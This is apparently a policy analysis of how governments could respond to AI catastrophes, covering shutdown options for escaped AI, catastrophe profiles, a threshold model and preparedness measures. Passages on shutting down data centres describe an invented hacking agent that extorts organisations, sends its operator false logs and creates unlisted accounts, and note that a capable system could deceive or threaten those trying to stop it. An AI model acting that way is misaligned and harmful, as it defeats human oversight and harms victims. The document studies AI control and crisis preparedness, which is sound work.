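To disable other countries' infrastructure with an electromagnetic pulse, the United States would have to explode nuclear weapons above those countries. Unless it had convinced them of its purpose beforehand, Vermeer writes, this would look "exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike". Nuclear-armed states might fire back, and the United States would then face a second threat to its existence.

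An internet shutdown is less likely to start a nuclear war, but it would be just as hard to interpret. Suppose China's foreign internet connections fail and its government sees only two possible explanations, an American attack or an American attempt to stop a rogue AI. If it had considered an attack twice as likely beforehand, and the two would look identical, it would put the chance of an attack at two in three.

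A warning from Washington would help only as far as Beijing believed it. If Beijing thinks an honest shutdown is nine times as likely as an attack to come with a warning, its estimate of the chance of an attack falls to 18%. If it thinks attackers often send false warnings, so that an honest shutdown is only twice as likely to come with one, its estimate falls to 50%. These figures are invented too, but they show why a message sent in the middle of a crisis may not be enough. Other governments would also have to work out who or what had caused a sudden American shutdown, and players in the exercises run by Smith and colleagues had trouble with attribution.

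Even if war were avoided, the United States would be asking to share control of frontier AI with countries whose grids, banks or hospitals it had disabled. Those countries would have learned that it was willing to harm them without asking, even if for a good reason. China might respond by building networks that no American company could affect and keeping its own AI programme as protection. A self-copying American tool that broke into Chinese computers would have a similar effect, since it would technically be a cyberattack.

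Acting only at home would avoid this but might not work. Gruetzemacher notes that no country could manage a widely spread system without either getting other countries' cooperation or violating their sovereignty. That is a reason to agree on shutdown procedures before a crisis, and Vermeer reaches the same conclusion because the options for a country acting alone are weak. If the United States and China switched off infected systems together, each could see the other accepting the damage, which might build some of the trust that a lone shutdown would destroy.

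### Shutting down identified data centres

Vermeer did not analyse local measures but suggests that authorities who could identify specific targets would do better to cut power to a group of data centres or a region than to use an electromagnetic pulse. Barnett and colleagues judge that shutting down an AI confined to data centres is fairly straightforward technically. They are unsure whether anyone could shut down an AI that had spread to large numbers of personal computers. Investigators would first have to find the machines, for example by tracing internet addresses, and they might fail.

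The law may be a bigger obstacle than the engineering. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut off power to an escaped AI system today. They set out six measures, from the most precise to the least:

1. detecting the problem
2. revoking the system's access to networks and accounts
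3. having the developer shut down the model
4. having the data centre's operator close the site
5. forcing network companies to disconnect it
6. cutting it off from the grid

In one invented example, a medium-sized company adapts a licensed model for commercial hacking work and runs it as an agent in rented data-centre space. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and demands payments disguised as consulting fees. The company notices nothing because the agent sends it false logs. Nobody can revoke all the agent's access because it has created accounts that nobody has listed. The original developer has no control over the adapted version or the machines it runs on.

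Officials could then ask the data centre's operator to close the site. If the operator refuses, they would realistically need a court order, which takes time. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system could cause these failures deliberately, by deceiving or threatening the people who would otherwise stop it. In a plain national emergency, officials might ignore the legal obstacles. Colgan and colleagues are more concerned about moderately dangerous systems, where nobody would feel entitled to ignore them.

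Cutting the grid connection is the weakest of the six measures because data centres have their own generators. In July 2026 the US Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to run on them during a heatwave, to leave more grid power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). If officials blacked out a whole region to stop one site, the homes around it would lose power at once, while the AI might keep running for days. That would fail Vermeer's condition on a small scale. To make the measure work, officials would also have to stop the generators or their fuel deliveries.

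In July 2026, two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that the triggers include a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage.

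Those triggers are reasonable for switching off one company's model but far too low for anything broader, since the cloud shutdown in the example above would cost $100 million in about ten minutes. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, considers it dangerously unclear who would operate such switches, what they would turn off and when it would be right to use them. Colgan and colleagues think current proposals focus too much on who decides and too little on how to carry out the decision.

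Narrow measures can work quickly when a company controls the model and cooperates. About a month before the Hugging Face break-in, the US Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). But those models had not escaped, and Anthropic was not resisting. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the login details an agent is using, which would not help much if the agent had secretly obtained others.

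A narrow shutdown also applies only within one country's borders. In September 2026, British peers called for emergency powers to switch off dangerous AI (Kelly, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, 2026). The government rejected the idea days later, reasoning that blocking a model inside Britain would achieve little if the same system remained available elsewhere (BBC report quoted in Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). That reasoning is less convincing for the United States, which has most of the computing power, but an American shutdown would still miss copies running in China.

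Axios describes a 2024 plan from CNAS for AI chips that stop working without a valid licence, which would let authorities switch off chips remotely, even in other countries. The countries that have the chips would need to agree that all advanced chips should include the feature, and existing versions of it are not yet secure enough against a determined attacker.

For governments that still hope to build a joint body, closing identified data centres is by far the best of these options while it is still possible. It does not disrupt hospitals, telephones or most computing, and other states have little reason to mistake it for an attack. Those states could also help check that a closed site stays closed, which would give inspectors some early practice. Delay makes this option less useful, because an escaped copy of the AI system can use smaller sites that are harder to find.

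But a quick, narrow shutdown would also limit the shock. If officials closed one building in Virginia and the danger ended there, many people would conclude that the existing arrangements had worked, and the US and Chinese governments would face little pressure to give up their own AI programmes. The broader shutdowns would convince everyone of the danger, though many people might blame the government that ordered them as much as the AI.

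## How different AI catastrophes compare

Governments' remaining capacity to act after an AI catastrophe depends on what the catastrophe damages, how fast and where it does so, and whether its cause continues. Together, these features make up its *catastrophe profile*. Six profiles cover a wide range of fears about AI: an engineered pandemic, an attack on power and networks, a financial collapse, uncontrolled AI agents, a military incident between nuclear powers, and slowly growing dependence on AI without any single shock.

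Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) made a pilot comparison of this kind in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They collected 28 crisis scenarios in four classes: biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control, and concentration of power. They listed 65 capabilities that a government might need and rated 13 of them against each scenario. For each pairing, they judged whether the scenario called for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it.

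Researchers found that existing institutions could partly handle the biological and cyber crises, but not loss of control or concentration of power. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them, while the biological scenarios required few. If each capability had an independent 90% chance of surviving the catastrophe, a response needing three of them would be possible 73% of the time, and one needing 12 only 28% of the time.

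The evidence is thin because the team rated each capability at most twice, and the team considers the results tentative. Scenarios within a class also differed from each other about as much as the classes did, so a class's profile is only a rough guide to any particular event.

### An engineered pandemic

A pandemic kills or disables people but leaves machines and networks working. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), part of the same RAND series as Robot Insurgency, describes ten exercises on such a pandemic with 119 senior officials, analysts and specialists. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a global pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

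The policies that players recommended depended on whether they thought AI merely strengthens an old biological threat or transforms it, and whether they thought it better to restrict AI models or to pursue the people who might misuse them. Their recommendations also depended on when they thought it right to escalate against a rival, and how much scientific and commercial progress they would give up for security.

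The first two judgements largely determine whether a pandemic would lead to pooling. A government that sees AI as one more tool for terrorists will pursue the terrorists and keep its own AI programme. The players gave top priority to better disease surveillance and early warning, and also proposed closer monitoring of weapons proliferation and more intelligence work. A state can do all this without giving up any control of frontier AI. As in Robot Insurgency, the exercises covered only the American response.

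A more international group was also reluctant to build new institutions. Severance, O'Prey and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, describe an exercise that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, held at the Munich Security Conference. Its 14 participants included former officials, biotechnology executives and a deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They faced an invented virus that an extremist group had engineered with AI biological design tools:

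| Date in the scenario | Cases | Deaths | What the participants learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July 2026 | 54,712 | 821 | The virus shows signs of engineering |
| 12 August 2026 | 363,333 | 9,715 | Investigators have identified the group and its AI tools |
| 14 August 2027 | About 857 million | About 60 million | Vaccination is just beginning |

None of the participants wanted to wait and see, but they showed a "limited appetite for creating entirely new regimes" and preferred to strengthen existing ones. They thought the most promising measure was to let only vetted researchers use the most powerful biological tools. So a fictional pandemic that killed about one person in 140, with a known culprit, did not make this group want a powerful new authority. Real deaths are much more persuasive than fictional ones, though, and the organisers had asked how to prevent misuse of biological tools,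 not how to control frontier AI.

COVID-19 supports the same conclusion, since the main obstacle to agreement was a lack of will. Roughly 15 million more people than usual died in 2020 and 2021, but diplomats could still meet by video throughout, and governments had years in which they were able to negotiate. Yet countries did not adopt the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding, until May 2025. NPR's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) reports that they got the votes only by postponing the most contentious details. They still disagree about how quickly a country must share data on a new pathogen, and what vaccines, drugs and tests others owe in return. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target for settling this.

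A deadlier virus could also shut down infrastructure, because people are needed to run it. According to *Models for managing the impact of an epidemic* (2015), a water treatment plant needs about 90% of its staff to keep running, and a refinery has to shut down if it loses 30%. If illness, fear and sick relatives kept 15% of workers at home, refineries would keep running but many water plants would not. Electricity grids also rely on highly skilled operators. *Data-driven Operation of the Resilient Electric Grid* (2020) notes that research on how grids survive emergencies has mostly looked at extreme weather and cyberattacks, and has assumed that these operators would be available.

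A pandemic would disrupt inspections early because inspectors have to travel, but governments can work around that. When airlines stopped flying in 2020, the IAEA chartered aircraft for its nuclear inspectors. Chip registers, cameras and links between capitals would mostly survive, so a joint body would still have much of what it needs to verify an agreement.

The pilot ratings may overstate the advantage of having existing health agencies. Mengesha and colleagues themselves note that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's official list of risks from 2008 to 2020, yet the country's plans did not account for a virus that people without symptoms could spread.

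### An attack on power and networks

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 shows that a brief cyberattack may change little. WannaCry was ransomware, software that locks a computer's files until the owner pays. Wilkinson and colleagues report that it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost about $8 billion worldwide. Some British hospital trusts shut down their own systems as a precaution because central advice had come too late. A security researcher stopped the spread on the evening of the first day by buying a web domain.

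Governments responded by strengthening their national cyber agencies and clarifying which attacks they considered unacceptable, but they did not pool authority. WannaCry exploited a known software flaw, so its lesson seemed to be that people should install updates.

An attack that cut off electricity for weeks would put much more pressure on governments, but nobody knows whether they would respond by pooling. If they blamed a hostile state, they might invest more in their own AI for defence.

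Unlike a pandemic, the attack would leave nearly all the experts, officials and inspectors alive, but they would have trouble reaching one another, paying anyone or consulting a chip register. The real outages described earlier took between half a day and 11 months to repair, depending mostly on whether equipment was intact and whether neighbours could help. The cause of the damage might end with the attack, or continue if intruders kept their access.

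The harm would also be uneven, because the United States and China have separate grids with different equipment. To persuade both governments to act, an attack would have to succeed against both countries' defences, or damage one country badly enough to frighten the other's government.

### A financial collapse

Suppose many banks and funds use AI trading agents built on the same model, and the agents all sell at once. Prices crash, lenders stop trusting each other, and companies cannot borrow to pay wages. But the electricity stays on, and the people who would have to negotiate a treaty can still work in their offices.

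A financial collapse involving AI would probably lead to new financial rules rather than shared control of AI. Chatham House suggests that the Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks involving AI. That would help governments respond, but it would also let them treat the collapse as a banking problem. In May 2010, automated trading helped drive American share prices down about 5% in a few minutes and then back up. Within five weeks, regulators approved automatic trading pauses for individual shares, without needing a treaty.

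The harm would be spread fairly evenly among the big economies, as it was in the 2008 financial crisis, though China's controls on money crossing its borders might protect it somewhat. Governments can stabilise banks within months, but the wider damage lasts longer. The United States did not regain all the jobs it lost in that crisis until 2014.

A financial crash would reduce governments' ability to spend more than their other capacities. They could probably still afford to verify a halt to AI development, which costs relatively little, but they might balk at paying for a shared AI project. A crash could also slow the AI race by ruining AI companies that depend on investors. The worst crash would be one in which AI agents corrupted the records of who owns what. Central banks could not restore those records by creating money, and people would stop trusting payments until someone had reconstructed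 them.

### Uncontrolled AI agents

Pooling addresses the cause most directly when AI agents that nobody controls are attacking several countries. Each government can then see that a rival's reckless AI development threatens it too. Players in the Robot Insurgency exercises wanted China as a partner once they knew that rogue agents were responsible, although some also wanted to keep developing American AI.

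This profile also leaves governments least able to act. Mengesha and colleagues found that the capabilities required only in the most extreme scenarios all involved containment, meaning cutting off compute, models, deployed systems or infrastructure. Governments would find these hard to improvise because private companies own most of the equipment. The team warns that a government with only some of the necessary capabilities "may effectively hold nothing", which matches the earlier rule that a task fails if any one capacity falls short.

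People and buildings might be unharmed at first, but trusted communications and records would be damaged, and a shutdown could then do further harm. A capable system might choose its targets, so the harm could be widespread or aimed at one country. Serious recovery cannot start until the AI agents are gone, and governments might never be sure that they are.

### A military incident between nuclear powers

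Wilkinson and colleagues write that an AI crisis could begin when an autonomous weapon misidentifies a target. For example, an AI-guided drone might sink a Chinese or American ship near Taiwan after mistaking it for an attacker. The death toll would be small, but leaders on both sides would know how close they had come to nuclear war.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 shows that this kind of fear can produce agreements quickly. Only one person, an American pilot, died from enemy fire. By the following August, Washington and Moscow had set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Their leaders had experienced the same danger and still had every capacity they needed to respond.

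But neither country gave up control of its weapons, and both arsenals kept growing for years. An AI incident might likewise lead to limits on autonomous weapons, which the two presidents' Shenzhen commitment already touches on, without affecting the companies that train frontier models. It could also lead to no limits at all. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, killing the Chinese pilot, China held the American crew for 11 days, and the two governments settled the matter with a carefully worded letter.

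A military incident between two states would usually end when both sides stood down, though the same weapons might stay in service. The main loss would be trust between the two governments whose cooperation a joint body most needs. If the incident escalated to a nuclear exchange, it would probably pass the disabling threshold at once. Few outcomes would therefore fall between almost no damage and almost total destruction.

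### Slow dependence on AI

People could also lose control without a disaster. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe a gradual process in which institutions hand important decisions to AI and people lose both meaningful influence and any realistic means of regaining it. They stress that delegation alone does not amount to this. People could still regain influence if they can overrule the AI, replace it or reform the institutions that use it.

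Suppose a ministry lets AI plan its budget and stops training people to do the work. If 10% of the staff who can do it unaided leave each year, about 35% remain after ten years. If the ministry needs 70% of the original number to manage without AI, it loses that ability in the fourth year, but people may not notice until the AI fails.

Under this profile, there may never be a day when the public sees what has happened, so there is almost no pressure towards pooling. Smaller incidents might not add any, because people tend to get used to whatever happens regularly, and RAND (2026) warns that damaging AI incidents could become a persistent feature of life. One of the power-concentration scenarios in the pilot study needed none of the 13 rated capabilities. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that either their list has a gap or an emergency response cannot solve some problems.

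Slow dependence on AI leaves electricity, money and chips intact, but destroys other things, mainly expertise and the practical ability to switch AI off. The countries that adopt AI fastest, probably the United States and China, would suffer most. Retraining would take years and would be possible only if some people still knew enough to teach.

Slow dependence also makes the other five profiles worse, because it reduces how severe any later shock must be to disable a government. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that a simultaneous failure of the few major AI providers could bring down banking, healthcare and food distribution. A country that still had people able to do this work would face a difficult week, while one without them might be unable to govern.

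### The profiles side by side

In this table, E marks a cell that rests mainly on real events, exercises or published studies, and J marks a judgement. No AI catastrophe on this scale has happened, so even E cells rely on comparisons with other events.

| Profile | Push towards pooling | Capacities it spares | Capacities it damages | Does the cause continue? | How evenly it strikes | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
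| Engineered pandemic | Weak to moderate (E) | Power, networks, chip records (E) | Skilled staff, travel for inspectors (E) | Until people are immune; others may copy the method (J) | Everywhere, but worse in poor countries (E) | About a year to a vaccine, then several more (E) |
| Attack on power and networks | Weak if brief (E), perhaps strong if it lasts weeks (J) | Experts and lawful leaders (E) | Communications, payments, records (E) | Only if intruders keep access (J) | Unevenly, grid by grid (E) | Half a day to about a year (E) |
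| Financial collapse | Weak, mostly towards financial rules (E) | Power, networks, staff (E) | Money, public trust (E) | Usually stops when trading does (J) | Fairly evenly among large economies (E) | Months for banks, years for jobs (E) |
| Uncontrolled AI agents | Strong if governments agree on the cause (J) | People and buildings, at first (J) | Trusted communications, records, experts' time (J) | Yes, by definition | Widely, or wherever the agents choose (J) | Unknown, perhaps never (J) |
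| Military incident | Strong for limits and hotlines, weak for pooling (E) | Nearly everything, unless it escalates (E) | Trust between the two governments (J) | Usually stops when forces stand down (J) | Directly affects both main AI powers (J) | Weeks for the crisis, years for trust (J) |
| Slow dependence | Very weak (J) | Power, money, chips (J) | Expertise, ability to manage without AI (J) | Yes (J) | Worst for the fastest adopters (J) | Years of retraining, or never (J) |

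The pressure on governments to pool control of frontier AI seems to depend less on how much harm an event does than on whether shared control would obviously have prevented it. Governments tend to fix the specific thing that failed. After Chernobyl they agreed to warn each other about nuclear accidents, and after the 2008 financial crisis they made banks hold more capital. They would probably respond to a pandemic by tightening control of biology, and to a drone accident by making rules for drones. Frontier AI itself would clearly be the thing to fix only if uncontrolled agents caused the catastrophe, and that row of the table has the least evidence.

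Real events may also combine profiles. A cyberattack could set off a market panic, and a pandemic that kept a fifth of grid engineers at home would prolong the disruption from the same cyberattack.

### A simple model of the two thresholds

How often a disaster would persuade governments without disabling them depends partly on how severity is distributed. There are usually many small disasters and a few enormous ones. Statisticians often describe this pattern with a Pareto tail, in which the chance that an event exceeds severity *s* is (*m*/*s*)ᵃ, where *m* is the smallest severity that the model covers. A smaller exponent *a* means that enormous events make up more of the total.

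Call the forcing threshold *F* and the disabling threshold *D*. Of the events that exceed *F*, a fraction (*F*/*D*)ᵃ also exceed *D*. The share that persuade governments and leave them able to act is therefore:

- 1 − (*F*/*D*)ᵃ, if *D* is greater than *F*
- zero, if it is not

All the numbers that follow are illustrative, since nobody has measured either threshold. With *F* = 10 and *a* = 1, the share is 75% if *D* is 40 but only about 17% if *D* is 12. The exponent matters too:

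| Exponent *a* | *D* = 40 | *D* = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 9% |
| 1 | 75% | 17% |
| 2 | 94% | 31% |

Statistical studies of war death tolls have found exponents of around 0.5. If AI catastrophes are similar, the outlook is worse than in the middle row, because an event big enough to persuade governments to act is quite likely to be far too big for them to act afterwards.

The share depends only on the ratio of the two thresholds, so halving *F* improves it as much as doubling *D*. The two changes have different effects on the number of useful events. Take 1,000 events with *m* = 1, *a* = 1, *F* = 10 and *D* = 12. A hundred exceed *F*, and 17 of those stay below *D*. Halving *F* to 5 raises that number from 17 to 117, while doubling *D* to 24 raises it only to 58. But doubling *D* also halves the number of events that disable governments, from 83 to 42, which would be very valuable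 even if no joint body followed.

### Where the model fails

The model treats severity as one quantity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses two, sorting AI risks by how many people they reach and how badly they affect each person, but neither measures the effect on a government's capacity to act. Suppose half of all catastrophes are pandemics, with *F* = 10 and *D* = 100, and half are blackouts, with *F* = 10 and *D* = 8. With *a* = 1, the share is 90% for pandemics and zero for blackouts, so the average of 45% is far from the value for either type.

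A military incident is likely to end either far below *D* or far above it, so it does not fit a smooth curve.

Clear attribution can also lower the forcing threshold, since governments have less to argue about when investigators can show that an AI system was responsible. In the Munich exercise, investigators identified the culprits and their tools within four weeks, partly because a virus carries evidence in its genes and leaves laboratories intact.

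An attack on networks can raise the threshold by destroying evidence. If *F* starts at 5 and rises by 0.9 for every unit of severity, an event must reach a severity of 50 to persuade anyone (5 + 0.9 × 50 = 50). If *D* is 40, governments would always lose the ability to act before they gained the will, even though *F* started well below *D*.

Some governments may have no forcing threshold. In the made-up race used earlier to illustrate Tan's model, both players deployed once the prize reached 12.5, however large the possible loss. But if each thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe and the other's only 75%, a possible loss of 100 lowers the prize at which both deploy to 6.25, and a loss of 200 lowers it to zero. A worse warning then makes both sides hurry, because each thinks the world would be safer if it deployed first.

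Finally, the model counts each event once, at its final size, so it doesn't account for time. After a pandemic or a crash ends at severity 30, below a disabling threshold of *D* = 40, governments can negotiate for as long as they remain willing. But a group of AI agents whose damage starts at 2 and grows by half each week passes *F* = 10 after about four weeks and *D* = 40 about 24 days later.

Governments would be both willing and able to act for only those 24 days. If *D* were 12, they would have about three days. The conventions after Chernobyl took five months, and at this rate of growth governments would have that long only if *D* were more than 6,000 times *F*.

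## Whether preparation can preserve the capacity to act

If governments were both willing and able to act for only 24 days, they could not negotiate a treaty from scratch, but they might sign one that their officials had already drafted. Preparation could also lower the forcing threshold, so that governments would be willing to act after a smaller disaster, or raise the disabling threshold, so that they would still be able to act after a larger one.

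| Preparation | Main effect | Use in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed triggers | Lower the forcing threshold | Governments must act once a defined event happens, without first debating how serious it is |
| Joint investigations | Lower the forcing threshold | Rivals see the same evidence about the cause |
| Hardened grids and networks | Raise the disabling threshold | Fewer services fail, and engineers restore them sooner |
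| Backup communications and continuity of government | Raise the disabling threshold | Someone can lawfully decide and can reach other capitals |
| Draft treaties | Shorten the time to agree | Negotiators fill the gaps in an existing text |
| Back-channels | Shorten the time to agree | Leaders can ask a rival what is happening within hours |
| AI security institutes with crisis powers | Shorten the time to agree | Ministers already know whose technical advice to follow |

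While a threat is still growing, saving time can help far more than moving either threshold. In the earlier example of AI agents whose damage grows by half each week, either doubling the disabling threshold or halving the forcing threshold would give governments about 12 more days. A draft prepared in advance that cut the talks from five months to ten days would save about 140 days. Hardening alone would have to raise the disabling threshold more than 3,000-fold to gain as much time.

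### Treaties kept ready

The Kigali Amendment of 2016 is a good precedent for drafting early. It extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that warm the climate. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that a full draft, led by the United States, was ready years before enough governments would accept it. Once enough were willing to accept it, they could agree fairly quickly.

On one view, a ready-made treaty has to meet three conditions. States must already agree on its scope, their main duties and, in general terms, how to check compliance. The text must come in separate parts, so that governments can use the ones that fit the crisis. Existing bodies must also be able to monitor or enforce at least some of it.

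After the hypothetical blackout, American and Chinese officials might have a draft agreement with separate chapters on stopping large training runs, inspecting the biggest data centres and running a shared laboratory. They could sign the first chapter in the third week, start on the second when flights resumed, and leave the third for later.

The draft agreement of November 2025 already contains much of the wording. Using it would save weeks of writing, but governments would still have most of the arguments over what to agree to, because researchers with no power to commit a government wrote it.

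### Deciding in advance what counts as an emergency

People can argue for months about whether an event was a warning shot. A trigger agreed beforehand would settle much of that argument, but governments have not agreed on one. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response.

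Somani and colleagues propose a plan for detection, escalation and containment. For detection, governments and developers would agree on a definition of loss of control and its warning signs, and governments would track compute. For escalation, developers would write down whom to alert and rehearse the process regularly, while governments would protect whistleblowers and consider compulsory reporting. For containment, developers would prepare fast, flexible ways to contain a system. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

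The hard part is choosing the trigger level. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades loss of control by level. At Level 5, the mechanisms for controlling the system are fundamentally compromised, attempts to correct it fail, and few options remain for containing it. A treaty that took effect only at Level 5 would probably come too late. A much lower trigger would produce false alarms, and governments would soon ignore them.

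Governments could make their responses more disruptive as the evidence gets stronger. For example, two governments could be required to speak within an hour if investigators found one copy of a model running on computers that its developer did not control. If copies turned up in both countries, a joint team would investigate. If the copies were still spreading after 48 hours, both countries would stop large training runs.

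Each government would also have to accept the evidence that the trigger condition had been met. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend joint investigations and give the example of Britain and the EU together blaming Russia for hostile cyber activity. Agreeing was fairly easy for them because they were allies. Washington and Beijing would need to agree beforehand which logs investigators may see and who may copy them.

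### Institutes and back-channels

Several countries have AI safety or security institutes that test models and advise ministers. Wilkinson and colleagues propose giving them a formal role in crisis response, more money, and staff who work close to political leaders. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was still new when WannaCry struck in 2017, but its technical credibility allowed it to coordinate the response.

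They also want cross-border teams of experts who could diagnose an incident and help stop it. They think it would be most feasible to start with allies that already share intelligence, such as the G7 or the "Five Eyes" countries. Such a team could be very useful in London or Ottawa, but it would leave out China, and a joint body needs China's agreement. The American institute also can't realistically take on a large crisis role for now, because its budget is only $10 million.

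Contact with China would have to come through other channels. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together scientists from both countries and elsewhere since 2023. Wilkinson and colleagues expect large forums that work by consensus to be too slow in an emergency, though these forums can settle common terms that diplomats then use in private. Countries such as Singapore, Switzerland and Qatar could offer neutral places to meet. The new American-Chinese channel for reporting AI incidents is a start, if it does not rely on networks an attack would disable.

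### Keeping a government in office and in touch

Continuity of government means arrangements that keep lawful decision-making going after a country loses leaders, buildings or networks. The usual arrangements are a line of succession, deputies with written authority, a backup workplace, backup communications systems and copies of essential records.

Succession to the American presidency is well organised, but Congress is more vulnerable. Governors in most states can appoint temporary senators, whereas the Constitution requires elections to fill seats in the House of Representatives. Under a 2005 law, states must normally hold those elections within 49 days if more than 100 seats are empty. The Senate could therefore approve a treaty weeks before a full House could vote to fund it.

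Backup communications can be simple. Shortwave radio signals bounce off the upper atmosphere, so two capitals can use them without working equipment in between. A 50-page treaty contains about 150,000 characters, or 1.2 million bits, which a 2,400-bit-per-second link would send in a little over eight minutes. A single inspection camera producing 2 million bits per second would need more than 800 such links. Emergency radio would therefore help governments agree to stop AI development much more than it would help them verify the stop.

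Governments can preserve records by keeping copies abroad. Estonia keeps copies of important state databases, including its population and land registers, in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg that has legal protection similar to a diplomatic mission's. The United States and China could each leave a sealed copy of their chip register in a neutral country. If inspectors suspected that an intruder had altered the live version, they could compare it with the sealed copy.

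### Riding out the race

RAND researchers have proposed hardening on a much larger scale. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) responds to the fear that an all-out race to artificial general intelligence could lead to war. Inspired by the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, it proposes that the United States make its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

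In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr explains that neither side in the Cold War gained by striking first, because the other could launch a nuclear retaliation even after a surprise attack. A country whose AI data centres and public services could survive an attack would similarly have less to fear from a rival. Mazarr proposes protecting critical infrastructure, training the public and preparing services to run at a reduced level. He also proposes that Washington and Beijing formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes.

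These measures would raise the disabling threshold, but some would make a joint body's work harder. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure so that nobody can destroy it all at once. The November draft would instead gather chips in declared buildings where inspectors can count them. Hidden data centres would also be harder to close if an uncontrolled AI system got into them. Hardening grids, hospitals and hotlines has no such drawback, so a government that wanted to keep pooling possible would start with these.

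### What existed in late 2026

By December 2026, governments had written many rules for reporting incidents to the authorities, but fewer on how the authorities would respond.

| Measure | Status | Duty to report | Help with responding |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 24 hours, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Developers must publish and follow safety plans |
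| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | 72 hours for safety incidents | Similar safety plans |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but a way to comply with binding law | Two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; five for serious cybersecurity breaches | Developers' safety plans, with levels of risk defined in advance |
| China's emergency guidelines | Guidance, updated in September 2025 | Part of the response phase | Procedures for four phases of an emergency |
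| White House Accord | Voluntary | None with a fixed deadline | Company safety teams, auditors and internal controls |
| Britain's cyber bill | Not yet law | 24 hours for serious cyberattacks | Tougher security rules for essential services and data centres |
| Manchester Compact | Proposal for 2027 | Quick reporting by developers | People able to notice a failing system and step in |

The details in the first four rows come from *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The guidelines for companies define four levels of severity and cover prevention, early warning, response and recovery. China has used the same four phases for natural disasters and epidemics, so officials would at least be familiar with them.

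Chinese rules still deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems, but regulators can move fast. In early 2026, many Chinese companies and local governments adopted OpenClaw, an AI agent that could delete emails and important business data if it misunderstood its user. Central regulators soon restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. Zhang and colleagues count the OpenClaw episode as a limited case of harmful autonomous behaviour, far less severe than the catastrophes they have in mind.

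The United States had no comparable federal law. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) notes that the June order did not compel companies to share information about their newest models. The White House Accord followed in September, and in December its six signatories agreed to a schedule. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each must form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a board-level review by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

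Those controls are partly meant to stop models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That could prevent some incidents, but companies can abandon voluntary promises. Zhang and colleagues report that eight of the 20 companies that made safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul failed to honour them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing the difficulty of acting alone. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the Accord legal force.

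Britain wants to agree on the Manchester Compact during its 2027 G20 presidency. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims: people can control AI and intervene when it goes wrong, developers disclose risks and incidents, independent experts can check their work, and AI serves the public good. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government would seek the agreement before introducing an AI law at home. None of the four aims would create a joint body or give one country a say over another's AI programme.

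### Reporting an incident and responding to it

Most of the reporting laws tell officials about an incident but do not supply people who can trace an AI agent, authority to close a data centre or a way to contact the Chinese government. Without these, a report is of little use. Even work on "emergency preparedness" can be mostly about prevention. Zhang and colleagues, for example, say that they are more interested in fire-resistant buildings than in fire escapes.

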